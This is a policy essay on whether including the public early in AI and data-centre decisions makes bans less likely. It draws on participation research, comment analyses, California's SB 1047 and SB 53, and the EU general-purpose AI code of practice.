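Campaign promises may also weaken once a candidate takes office. Amy Acton, Ohio's governor-elect, supports a "conditional moratorium" under which companies must cover all utility costs and employ only union labour. A company with enough money could meet those terms and keep building.

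## Why might early inclusion make a ban less likely, or more likely?

The data-centre votes don't show whether early consultation would have prevented any of the bans. Researchers have much more data on older disputes over where to put wind farms, waste sites and other unwelcome projects. People who take part in these decisions are usually more satisfied afterwards. It is less clear that they sue or obstruct less often, and lawsuits and obstruction can halt a project.

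### Objections and compromises

The simplest argument for early inclusion is that outsiders know things the designers don't. If they object while the plans are still on paper, the designers can change them easily. Once the project exists, the only choice may be to put up with it or stop it. *The Effects of Public Participation*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's 2008 review of environmental decision-making, describes studies of scientific assessments of problems such as ozone depletion. The assessments that involved more stakeholders seemed to have more influence on policy, partly because those people supplied local knowledge.

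Outsiders may also suggest, or at least accept, something between no rule and a ban. Suppose a patients' association hopes that advanced AI will lead to new treatments but fears a serious accident. The value of any policy to the association is

$$v = b - p \times h$$

where $b$ is the benefit its members expect, $p$ is the probability of an accident and $h$ is the harm an accident would do. With no rule, let the benefit be 10, the probability 0.3 and the harm 40, so the value is 10 − 12 = −2. A ban removes both the benefit and the risk, so it is worth 0. Assume that any campaign for a ban succeeds, and that it costs the association 1.

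Without another option, the association campaigns for a ban, because it values a ban at −1 and no ban at −2. Suppose officials invite it to discuss the rules, and the talks produce a plan for independent tests before release. Testing lowers the benefit to 9 and the probability of an accident to 0.1. The expected loss from accidents is then 4, so the association values this plan at 9 − 4 = 5. It stops campaigning for a ban, and the developer also prefers testing to closing.

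With different payoffs, inclusion leads to a ban. A translators' union fears the same accident but expects a benefit of only 2, which testing would cut to 1. The union wants a ban from the start but does nothing, because without experts or organisers a campaign would cost it 12. A seat on the drafting committee brings documents, contacts and money for staff, which lower the cost to 2. The union then rejects testing and campaigns for a ban.

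| | Patients' association | Translators' union |
|---|---|---|
| Value of no rule | −2 | −10 |
| Value of testing | 5 | −3 |
| Value of a ban, after campaigning from outside | −1 | −12 |
| Value of a ban, after campaigning from inside | −1 | −2 |
| Result without inclusion | Ban | No rule |
| Result with inclusion | Testing | Ban |

Like the union, the patients could end up campaigning for a ban if they learned by taking part that the tests barely worked. If testing lowered the probability of an accident only to 0.28, it would be worth −2.2 to them. They would then have good reason to go back to campaigning for a ban, since the compromise wouldn't protect them.

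A developer that cared only about avoiding a ban would invite the patients and keep the union out. It might also leave out anyone who couldn't threaten it. IHRB similarly notes that community benefit agreements depend heavily on a community's capacity and bargaining power.

The example also exaggerates what inclusion does, because the patients change their minds because of the testing rule, not because they were included. Officials could have written that rule by themselves if they had known the patients would accept it. Inclusion matters when officials can't guess which compromise people want, or when people wouldn't trust a compromise they had no part in.

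When there are several groups, a compromise can also lose a vote that it ought to win. Suppose a third of voters rank no rule first, then testing, then a ban. Another third rank testing first, then a ban, then no rule. The rest rank a ban first but prefer no rule to testing, because they think weak tests would make AI look safe. No rule then beats testing, testing beats a ban, and a ban beats no rule, each by two to one, so the result depends on the order of the votes. If the people who want a ban accept testing as their second choice, testing beats both alternatives.

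Deliberation seems to make rankings more orderly in this way. A deliberative poll surveys the members of a mini-public before and after they discuss an issue. According to the National Academies, participants in these polls came closer to agreeing on how the options related to each other. But they didn't converge on a favourite, and they were as likely to become more polarised as less polarised.

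### Do losers accept a fair process?

The psychologist Tom Tyler is the best-known advocate of the theory that fair procedures make an authority seem legitimate, and that people then feel obliged to follow its rules even when nobody is checking. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divide procedural justice into fair decision-making, in which people can speak and officials are neutral, and fair treatment, in which officials show respect and have motives that people trust. On this theory, a group that wanted a ban might accept a testing rule if officials gave it a fair hearing.

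The National Academies describe an experiment in which Arvai gave 378 people the same information about the risks and benefits of a nuclear generator on a NASA space mission. Some read that experts had made the decision, and others read that it was based equally on expertise and public participation. The second group supported the decision more, although both groups ranked the risks similarly. This suggests that public participation can increase support for a decision even among people who didn't take part. But the subjects were only reading about a decision, and few of them probably cared about it as much as a campaigner would.

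*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 27 Swedish experiments that varied how a group made a decision and compared people who got the outcome they wanted with people who didn't. Eighteen used imagined decisions, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration.

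Getting the outcome they preferred consistently affected people's acceptance of a decision about twice as much as the procedure did, even when the procedure was a direct vote, which is probably the most effective one a government has. It rarely mattered whether experts or elected representatives decided. In another experiment with 1,001 Swedish adults about banning begging, a referendum produced no significantly greater acceptance than a council decision.

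People who dislike a decision also tend to think less of the procedure. The outcome affected ratings of fairness in 25 of the 27 experiments. In separate work, Esaiasson and co-authors found that politicians won more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion, as long as citizens believed the politicians had paid attention, which people who disliked the decision found hard to believe.

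This is a problem for the inclusion claim, because the people most likely to campaign for a moratorium are the ones a compromise would disappoint. A fair process may have more effect on people with weak preferences, like the residents of Sabattus who were only mildly interested in data centres. The effect could also be slower. Tyler and Rasinski, in *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Acceptance of Unpopular U.S. Supreme Court Decisions*, propose that fair procedure works indirectly, by making the institution more legitimate. If so, a good consultation might do little to increase acceptance of the first AI rule and more to increase acceptance of a regulator's later ones. Esaiasson and colleagues also allow for this slower effect, but their experiments measured reactions only to single decisions.

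### Building trust before an accident

The psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In research on nuclear power from around that time, bad events changed people's reported trust far more than good ones did. Poortinga and Pidgeon found the same pattern in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food.

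The asymmetry is a reason to start early, since a regulator who waits until after an accident will rebuild trust slowly. But if one accident undoes the trust built over years of good meetings, there may be little left when the regulator needs it. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) provides a bit more encouraging evidence from two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply. People's responses depended on how much they already trusted the industry, as well as on whether the news was good or bad. People who already trust a regulator might therefore forgive it more. All of this evidence comes from questionnaires, which did not measure what voters demanded after a real accident.

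The patients' association can illustrate why trust matters more after an accident. Let $q$ be the probability, in its view, that the developer will really carry out the tests. If the developer doesn't, the association is back to no rule, at −2. It should accept the deal when

$$5q - 2(1 - q) > -1$$

which means when $q$ is above one in seven. Now suppose an accident convinces its members that the chance of disaster without tests is 0.6 rather than 0.3. No rule is then worth −14, and $q$ has to be above 68%. The same accident will probably have lowered $q$. A promise that would have satisfied the patients a year earlier may no longer be enough.

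Slovic sees these conflicts as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by social and technological changes that systematically destroy trust, rather than as a result of public ignorance. If that's right, more openness might not help, because open hearings can reveal failures as well as good intentions. People may be better off knowing about those failures, even if it makes them less trusting.

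### How inclusion can help opponents

Opponents often have the most reason to attend public meetings. *Planning Process Fairness and Attitudes* (Firestone and Hoen, 2017) reports on a survey of people living near American wind farms. Among residents who had known about a project before construction, only 8% had opposed it at that stage, but opponents made up 31% of those who spoke at meetings. A meeting can introduce opponents to each other and put their arguments to neighbours who hadn't thought about the project. Officials who judge opinion by the speeches may also conclude that a project is much less popular than it is.

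Each additional party can make agreement harder, particularly if everyone has to consent. If each party has a 90% chance of accepting a deal, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accept is 59% with five parties and 31% with eleven. Leach's review of 25 studies of participation in the US Forest Service, which the National Academies summarise, found mixed results. Ten studies treated broad participation as a key to success, and six reached the opposite conclusion.

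Organisers can avoid the problem by leaving out difficult people, but those people may object later. Beierle and Cayford give two examples in *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation* (2001). In the early 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency negotiated rules for cleaner petrol with business, environmental and public-interest groups. The groups found creative compromises, but nobody had consulted the drivers who would pay for them, and people at a hearing in Milwaukee were furious. Near Rochester, New York, eleven people chosen by the state conservation agency agreed on a plan to control deer numbers. Protesters came to the press conference, opponents delayed the plan in court, and someone left fake pipe bombs at the homes of two supporters.

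People may also conclude, as New Haven's residents seem to have done, that officials only want approval for a decision they have already made. *Public involvement usually leads to better environmental decision making* (2008), a news report on the National Research Council's review, reports its advice that agencies should say at the outset how they intend to use the public's input. If Slovic is right about the asymmetry, a sham consultation could lose more trust than a sincere one would gain.

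### What happened in 239 environmental cases

Beierle and Cayford collected the largest set of cases. They screened more than 1,800 published case studies of Americans taking part in environmental decisions, kept 239, and coded each for more than 100 features, usually as low, medium or high. They dropped the scores with the weakest evidence. About half the cases involved negotiations or other groups seeking consensus, and most of the rest involved hearings, workshops or advisory committees.

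The process scored high on resolving conflict in 61% of the 165 cases with enough information. It scored high on building trust in only 45% of 86 cases, and low in 41%. Consensus-seeking groups did better than hearings on every goal. The National Academies report that in Beierle and Cayford's later work, over 90% of negotiations and mediations were highly successful, compared with under a quarter of public meetings and hearings.

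These scores measured success among the people taking part. In at least 36% of the 73 consensus-seeking cases that resolved a conflict, agreement was possible or easier because organisers had excluded a group, dissenters had left, or participants had avoided a contentious issue. Most of the other case studies didn't contain enough information to tell whether this had happened. The more intensive processes were also less likely to seek the views of the wider public. A developer could therefore reach a very satisfying agreement with a few groups and learn almost nothing about how likely a ban was.

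The National Research Council drew on more than this dataset and concluded that participation improves environmental decisions on average, but sometimes produces worse results than a less participatory process would have. Two of the comparisons in its review covered people's actions as well as their opinions.

Langbein compared six ordinary rule-makings at the Environmental Protection Agency with eight in which the affected groups negotiated the rule. The 152 participants interviewed rated the negotiated rules better on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the science and the likelihood that a rule would survive a legal challenge. But the negotiated rules led to just as much litigation. With only fourteen rules, Langbein could easily have missed a modest difference, though probably not a large one.

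In studies of American estuaries, stakeholders at 20 sites with a participatory planning programme reported more trust and agreement than those at 10 sites without it, but did worse on a measure of actual cooperation. The problems may have been harder at the sites that joined, or attitudes may be easier to change than behaviour. However, in a study of 40 partnerships for managing natural resources, those that represented all stakeholders met less resistance.

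So far, inclusion appears to have a smaller and less certain effect on lawsuits and resistance, the outcomes closest to a halt, than on satisfaction.

### What wind-farm neighbours thought was fair

In 2016, Firestone and Hoen's project surveyed 1,705 people living within five miles of a modern turbine, across about 250 wind farms in 24 states. The researchers studied fairness using only the 1,261 who had moved in before construction, because people who choose to live beside an existing wind farm probably mind it less. This precaution was sensible, since *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors*, from the same project, found that local attitudes improved over time as people selected themselves into the area.

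Among residents who knew about the project in advance, only 13% agreed that they personally had a say in planning it, and 24% that the community could influence the outcome, but 54% thought the process was at least somewhat fair. In a regression, perceived fairness was about five times as strongly linked to having an open and transparent developer as to having a say, and two to three times as strongly as to being able to influence the outcome.

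A transparent developer and a chance to influence the result were also associated with a better opinion of the wind farm itself. *Reconsidering barriers to wind power projects*, the published version of the analysis, reports that these links held after accounting for how the turbines looked and sounded. Compensation seemed to matter less. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Wind Project Neighbor Attitudes Mostly Positive, National Survey Reveals*, Hoen said that people who received it were more positive, but "not dramatically so".

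Informing people is near the bottom of Arnstein's ladder, but whether neighbours saw the wind farm as fair was more closely linked to the developer's openness than to having a say in the plans. If openness causes people to see a project as fair, a company could reduce some opposition with little effort by telling residents the truth early, and the secrecy agreements around data centres would be a serious mistake. However, neighbours may have remembered the developer as honest because they liked the wind farm.

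### Nuclear waste in Finland and Nevada

Finland and the United States took very different approaches to burying used nuclear fuel. Finnish law gives a municipality an absolute veto over a nuclear facility on its land. Posiva, the company responsible for the waste, investigated several sites, and in January 2000 the council of Eurajoki, on the west coast, voted 20 to 7 to accept the repository. Parliament approved the decision the next year with almost no opposition.

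In 1987 the US Congress told the Energy Department to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, as a permanent repository for used fuel from nuclear power plants. Nevada's governor vetoed the site in 2002, and Congress overrode the veto. The state kept fighting, the Obama administration abandoned the project, and the country still has no such repository.

Comparing Eurajoki with Nevada suggests that a veto can make people more willing to agree. Eurajoki's council could keep talking to Posiva without committing itself, whereas Nevada could influence the project mainly by obstructing it. This goes against the prediction that adding a veto point makes a halt more likely.

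But the two places differed in other ways. Eurajoki already had nuclear reactors, which brought jobs and tax revenue. Nevada had no nuclear power plants, and the government had tested nuclear weapons there. Nevada's senator Harry Reid was also Senate majority leader when the Obama administration gave up on the site. Finland might have found a willing town under other rules, and Nevada might have used a binding veto immediately if it had had one. Frontier AI also differs from both cases because it has no host town to bargain with.

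### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

If companies consult mostly where they expect trouble, as they may with data centres, consultation can look harmful even when it works. Suppose half of 100 projects are contested, and early consultation takes place on most of those but few of the others. It cuts the risk of a halt by a third, from 60% to 40% for contested projects and from 15% to 10% for uncontested ones. The projects with consultation can still be halted more often than those without it, because more of them were contested to begin with.

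| Type of project | Projects | Halted |
|---|---|---|
| Contested, with early consultation | 40 | 16 |
| Contested, without it | 10 | 6 |
| Quiet, with early consultation | 10 | 1 |
| Quiet, without it | 40 | 6 |

Of the 50 projects with early consultation, 17 (34%) end in a halt, compared with 12 of the 50 (24%) without it. A researcher who compared only the totals would conclude that consultation causes bans.

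Surveys taken after a decision have a different bias, because people who like the result tend to remember the process as fair. Esaiasson's experiments show that this happens even when the procedure is the same. This bias probably inflates the link between fairness and attitudes in the wind survey, which asked people about planning that had sometimes happened years earlier. Firestone and Hoen allowed for people's general views on wind power, but someone can favour wind power and still dislike a nearby wind farm. A better study would interview residents before they knew the outcome and again afterwards.

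Someone who enjoyed a negotiation may rate its science and cost-effectiveness highly too, so Langbein's 13 favourable measures may partly reflect one good impression. The National Academies warn of this halo effect and of possible bias in the research, since people who study participation often believe in it.

Some of the most useful cases are missing. If a developer drops a bad site after a few conversations with residents, there is no dispute to write about. The wind survey covered only completed projects, so it couldn't include places where an unfair process had stopped a wind farm, or where a fair process had given residents enough information to reject one. Firestone and Hoen call for research on these failed projects.

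Most studies also stop measuring when the process ends, or soon after. The negotiators who wrote the petrol rules would have looked successful in a survey taken the day they agreed, before the drivers in Milwaukee heard about the price.

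## Does taking part in drafting change frontier AI rules?

Company staff and academics have changed frontier AI rules by helping to draft them. Most members of the public could only send in written comments, and researchers have found little sign that these comments changed governments' decisions. None of these governments was considering a moratorium, so their consultations test the inclusion claim only indirectly, but they do show whose demands reach the final text.

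### Written comments in three countries

*Lost in Translation* compares consultations that Australia, the United States and Colombia held in 2023 and 2024. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, and Colombia about a draft national roadmap. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about open-weight models, whose developers publish the models' numerical parameters so that others can run and modify them.

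| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 510, of which 447 public | 326 | 73 |
| Time to respond | Two months | Five weeks | Just over a week |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of public submissions) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
| Outreach | Website, roundtables and an online town hall | Official notice and speeches at Washington think tanks | Website and social media |
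| What officials published afterwards | A response linking concerns to planned measures | A report with few specifics about the comments | A final roadmap much like the draft |

The researchers judged outreach by how each government had announced its consultation and whether it had tried to reach people who don't normally follow policy. They judged influence by looking for published evidence that officials had used the comments. They concluded that all three governments had acknowledged the public's input but none had been responsive to it.

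Colombia is the clearest case. The science ministry told the researchers that it had analysed the comments carefully and added relevant contributions to the roadmap. But it published the final version six days after the consultation closed. That version had the same structure and content as the draft, and the ministry did not mark any changes as coming from the public.

Australia's rating, the same as Colombia's, seems harsh, since Australian officials linked submissions asking for specialised oversight with their decision to set up a temporary expert group. The group may have been too small a concession to count, or officials may have wanted it anyway.

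The method can't settle such questions because it relies on what governments publish. Officials may change their minds after reading a comment and never mention it, or they may credit the public with a decision they had already made. The three consultations also covered different subjects. Australia's coincided with the official report on Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully used automation to claim back welfare payments, and the timing may have made people more eager to respond. *Lost in Translation* stresses that less than 1% of each population took part, but a higher number wouldn't have solved the main problem, which is that the participants chose themselves, because a thousand people chosen at random can represent a country better than a hundred thousand volunteers.

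In the American consultation, NTIA asked 52 questions, but most respondents answered only one or two, according to *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025). Most of those who gave their names had a direct stake in the issue, and few consumers responded. Aaronson's main criticism is that NTIA never engaged with the responses and gave no details of them in its final report.

Even so, the commenters may have got what they wanted. Most supported open models, though they worried about the risks, and in July 2024 NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for now. The wider public might have preferred something stricter. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which Aaronson cites, 23% supported open-sourcing powerful models, 47% opposed it and 30% didn't know.

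The poll should be read with some caution because the AI Policy Institute favours regulation and "powerful" is a loaded word. But if the gap is real, it suggests the inclusion claim could come true for an unflattering reason, which is that the people who answer consultations like the technology more than everyone else does. Consultation could then make restrictions less likely even though opposition had not fallen.

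### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on a national AI Action Plan and received 10,068 comments. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely and used a language model to sort the full set. The model gave each commenter one or two of six labels, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate".

Technology companies mostly wanted light regulation and a national law that would override state laws, and venture capital firms took this position furthest. Anthropic was an exception, arguing that the government should require tests if there was evidence of critical national security risks. Civil rights and digital rights groups wanted audits for bias, legal redress for people harmed by AI, and more freedom for states to experiment.

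The researchers' "civil society" category is too broad to show much about the public, though. Its 9,318 comments include those from private individuals, PepsiCo, JPMorgan Chase and every trade association.

The analysis also handled calls to stop AI poorly, because none of its six labels described that view. Carvão and colleagues told the model to discard comments that were unserious, off-topic or too vague, and it discarded 485. One of their examples is a comment that called AI a scam with no place in America's future. Another 463 comments fitted only one label. Many of these commenters said training AI on creative works was theft, and some wanted a halt to further development. The researchers say they weren't judging the discarded views, only leaving out comments without constructive or actionable input. But wanting AI stopped is a policy position, even when someone expresses it in two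 angry sentences. Officials who filter comments in the same way would underestimate how many people want a halt.

The White House published its AI plan on 23 July 2025. *AI in every home*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compares the plan with comments from 755 organisations. The plan matched what many of them wanted on AI education, data centres, energy and cooperation between government and business. It left out three common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented had also raised copyright.

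Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Whose Voice Counts?* by using software to find the main topics in the submissions and the plan. They found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and gave less space to individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives. Reactions to the plan fit this finding. Meta and IBM praised parts of it, while more than 100 civil society groups and academic institutions signed a rival "People's AI Action Plan", as Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* reports.

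Companies may have had little influence on the plan, even where it matched their requests. In January, before anyone could comment, Trump had already ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. If the White House already agreed with the industry, it would have produced a similar plan without the comments. The plan also included ideas that few organisations had asked for, such as making "woke AI" a priority. And it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding on funding. *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, objected that this revived parts of the freeze on state laws that the Senate had just rejected.

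State and local governments wanted local communities to have the authority to decide on infrastructure projects, according to the Conference Board, a business research group. The plan ignored this request and promised faster permits for data centres instead. The request looks more important in hindsight, because hundreds of local governments used their existing powers to block data centres the next year. A bigger local role in 2025 might not have prevented those bans, since it could also have given opponents another way to stop projects.

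### Do commenters win with evidence?

The Action Plan was only advice, and the White House had no legal duty to answer the comments. American agencies do have to consider comments before they issue a binding rule, but researchers disagree about how much those comments matter, according to a review of earlier work in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). Some studies found that agencies respond to comments, especially those from businesses. But a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that agencies hadn't changed the binding text in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies may cite comments mainly to protect themselves in court.

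One theory of business influence is "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues tested part of this theory by counting the sources cited in 2,664 comments on AI from 40 federal consultations. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

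This is good news for outsiders who worry that they can't compete on expertise. But being cited doesn't prove influence, and companies can also reach officials through lobbying, congressional testimony and the press. The sample also leaves out most ordinary people, because the researchers kept only substantial comments. They removed 10,452 short ones, about four fifths of which individuals had written.

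Businesses may also have an advantage because they keep to one subject. In *DOCKET* (2026), a study of American rulemaking in general, 63% of industry comments focused on economics, while individuals commented on many more concerns. An official can more easily summarise a hundred letters about compliance costs than a hundred about jobs, art, privacy and extinction.

### California's vetoed bill

California offers a better test of participation than these comment exercises because legislators tried twice to write a frontier AI law, and experts advised the state in between. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable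 risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

The bill also required a developer, before training a covered model, to be able to halt the training promptly and switch off every copy of the model under its control. The developer would decide when to do so, but had to set out those conditions in its safety plan. The attorney general could have asked a court for an order against a developer that broke the law, but no official could have turned a model off directly.

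The bill's unusual mix of supporters included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did some academics and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

Anthropic changed the bill's text by taking part. It sent detailed objections in July, and in August legislators accepted several of its proposals, dropping a planned state office for frontier models and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, observes that most other critics largely kept up their strong opposition despite substantial concessions.

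Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting. Taken at face value, these are reasons for a different law rather than a weaker one. Newsom also had reason to worry about an industry that pays a lot of California's taxes, so he may have had motives that he left out of his message.

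### The expert group and SB 53

Newsom then asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on AI safeguards. One of them was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly criticised SB 1047. The group published a draft in March 2025 and collected feedback through a form. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) followed that June and includes a chapter on the feedback and the resulting changes.

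The report names 24 reviewers of the draft, including supporters of SB 1047 such as Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Almost all of those with a listed affiliation come from universities or research centres. None is listed as representing an AI company, a union or a consumer group, though such groups could respond to the draft. The report also leaves out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental impact of data centres, two subjects on which many non-industry groups would have had the most to say. On Arnstein's ladder this process is placation, because the experts could advise but Newsom chose who led the work and kept the power to decide.

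Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill. They recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents. They also reported that evidence of some dangers, including AI helping novices develop biological weapons, had grown since the veto and even since their draft.

Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, which at first covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added the main transparency duties in July, a few weeks after the report came out. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

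| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Expert report (2025) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | Not among its principles | No |
| Don't release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Not among its principles | No |
| Publish a safety plan | Yes, with redactions | Favours public disclosure | Yes, for large developers |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | Favours outside evaluation | No, but developers must describe any use of outside evaluators |
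| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Yes | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 dropped the duties in SB 1047 that might have stopped a model and kept most of those that reveal information. Nearly all of SB 53's duties were already in SB 1047, so Wiener could have written much of the new law by removing whatever the governor disliked from the old bill. SB 53's close resemblance to the experts' report therefore doesn't show that the experts shaped it.

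SB 53's departures from the report are more informative. Bommasani and colleagues favoured outside evaluation, and a July version of the bill would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. They also warned against thresholds based on a company's size, since small firms can build influential and risky models, yet SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Both decisions made the law easier on companies. The experts' advice apparently wasn't enough to prevail against opposition from an important part of the industry.

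New York's governor also got a ban on releasing dangerous models removed from the RAISE Act, without first asking a group of experts to write a report. In both states, the governor could veto the bill and companies wanted it weakened. So the veto, with industry pressure behind it, is probably the best explanation for why California's second bill left out provisions from its first.

The report better explains what SB 53 gained between January and July. It gave Wiener a set of duties that came from the governor's own advisers, which made them awkward for the governor to veto. If so, taking part in the process made the final law stricter, though still milder than SB 1047. The experts helped to get moderate rules passed after a stricter bill had failed, which differs from the inclusion claim's prediction that they would talk people out of a ban.

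### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act leaves many details of its duties for general-purpose models to a code of practice. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a straightforward way to show compliance with the Act. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the drafting, including developers, academics, rights groups and copyright holders. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code followed in July.

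Some of these experts also worked on the California report. Bengio chaired the European group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of that report, was a vice-chair of the European group on transparency. The two processes therefore weren't independent, and the shared experts may explain some of the similarity between the results.

All participants could comment on the drafts and attend large online meetings. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued that this gave the companies privileged access. The workshops had a practical purpose, since providers would have to carry out the commitments and knew how their own testing worked. But a rights group that mainly dealt with the chairs in large online meetings had much less chance to answer the providers' objections.

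The providers could also refuse to sign, which gave them a stronger form of influence. A voluntary code is nearly useless if no major developer signs it, whereas a rights group that withdrew would only somewhat embarrass the Commission. Giving everyone the same number of meetings would not have removed this difference.

The code's requirements on fundamental rights became weaker during drafting. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. In the third draft, the chairs moved it to an optional list. The final code requires all of these developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks.

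The code's safety commitments were weakened less. Developers of the riskiest models don't have to publish as much as some campaigners wanted, but they must write a safety framework, report serious incidents and generally let independent evaluators test the model. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is as safe as one that has already passed, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. Even with these exceptions, the evaluation commitment goes further than SB 53.

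Industry pressure alone doesn't explain this pattern well, because companies also had plenty of reason to resist outside evaluation. The choice of chairs probably mattered. Several had worked on catastrophic risks for years, and they could rely on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which ties it to a model's most advanced capabilities. Rights groups could reply that the same definition mentions fundamental rights. Both readings are reasonable, so the drafters had a lot of discretion.

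Both sides complained about the final code. Rights groups thought it neglected discrimination, and authors' and publishers' organisations found the copyright chapter too weak. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. Complaints from both sides don't prove that a compromise is fair, since each side would have complained about a wide range of texts.

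The European case provides little evidence about bans. The Act already allowed developers to build these models if they managed the risks, and the drafters of the code had no power to change that. Participants joined before drafting began, but this wasn't early inclusion by the definition used here.

### Do broad coalitions help or hurt?

Groups with less power may join forces to influence the rules, but Leicht, a policy researcher who takes AI risks seriously, warns that this can backfire. In his account, safety advocates mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. To save the whole law at the last minute, they sided with a broad civil society coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and right-wing parties. Opponents could then attack the safety rules as part of a large and burdensome package.

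Leicht sees a similar danger in SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047, because critics could easily portray the union as wanting to slow AI down for its members' benefit. He concedes that the bill had sincere supporters across the political spectrum, which makes California a less clear example. When safety advocates instead agree with leading developers, civil society groups accuse them of helping those companies capture the regulator.

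Each ally can bring support, but each may also want a clause that creates new opponents. Suppose a bill has 48 votes in a chamber of 100, and a union offers 6 more in return for a jobs clause that will lose 3. The sponsor should accept, because the bill would then pass with 51. But if the bill already has 65 votes and its only obstacle is a governor, it doesn't need the extra votes, and the clause may give the governor another reason for a veto. SB 1047 passed both chambers comfortably, so new allies could help only by persuading Governor Newsom.

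The reply to Leicht is that a policy without broad support may not last. President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered frontier models, needed no votes in Congress, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Leicht recommends building expert institutions before binding rules, and cites the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States as successes. But such institutions need defenders too, because technical respectability doesn't protect them from a new president. The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had lost staff and money by July 2025, according to IAPP, even though the Action Plan gave the agency a lot of work. Leicht could fairly say that the institute's troubles support his view, since he had already warned that its link to Biden's order made it vulnerable.

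A coalition needs less agreement to block a policy than to pass one. The governors, child-safety groups and musicians who fought the freeze on state AI laws in 2025 disagreed about a great deal, but they only had to agree to oppose it. Supporters of a licensing law have to agree on which models need a licence, who grants it and what the tests are, and each decision may lose some of them. Calling for a moratorium is closer to blocking a policy. An illustrator who wants payment for training data, a translator who fears for her job and a scientist who fears extinction can all sign a petition for a pause without agreeing on what should end it. If outsiders organise broadly but have no hand in drafting, a halt may be the easiest policy for them to agree on.

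## Do ordinary people ask for bans after deliberating about AI?

The mini-publics that have discussed AI so far seem to have asked for rules, safeguards and sometimes more investment, but not for a halt. This fits the inclusion claim, but it is weak evidence because most organisers asked how AI should be used or regulated, and few gave participants much room to answer that companies should stop building it.

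### How a mini-public works

People who send written comments to governments select themselves. Organisers of a mini-public try to avoid this self-selection by choosing members by lot. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) gives a detailed account of one example, Belgium's 2024 panel, in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*.

The organisers posted invitations to 16,200 randomly chosen people, and 1,170 (about 7%) agreed to take part. From these they drew 60 who roughly matched the population in language, region, sex and social background, with extra places for people under 25. Each member received €320, and parents could get free child care. Only three people dropped out.

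The members met on three weekends between February and April. They first tried 15 AI applications and asked experts questions. They then discussed in small groups which effects of AI they did and didn't want, on themes they had picked. On the last weekend, experts criticised the members' draft, and the members revised it and voted on each of its nine messages.

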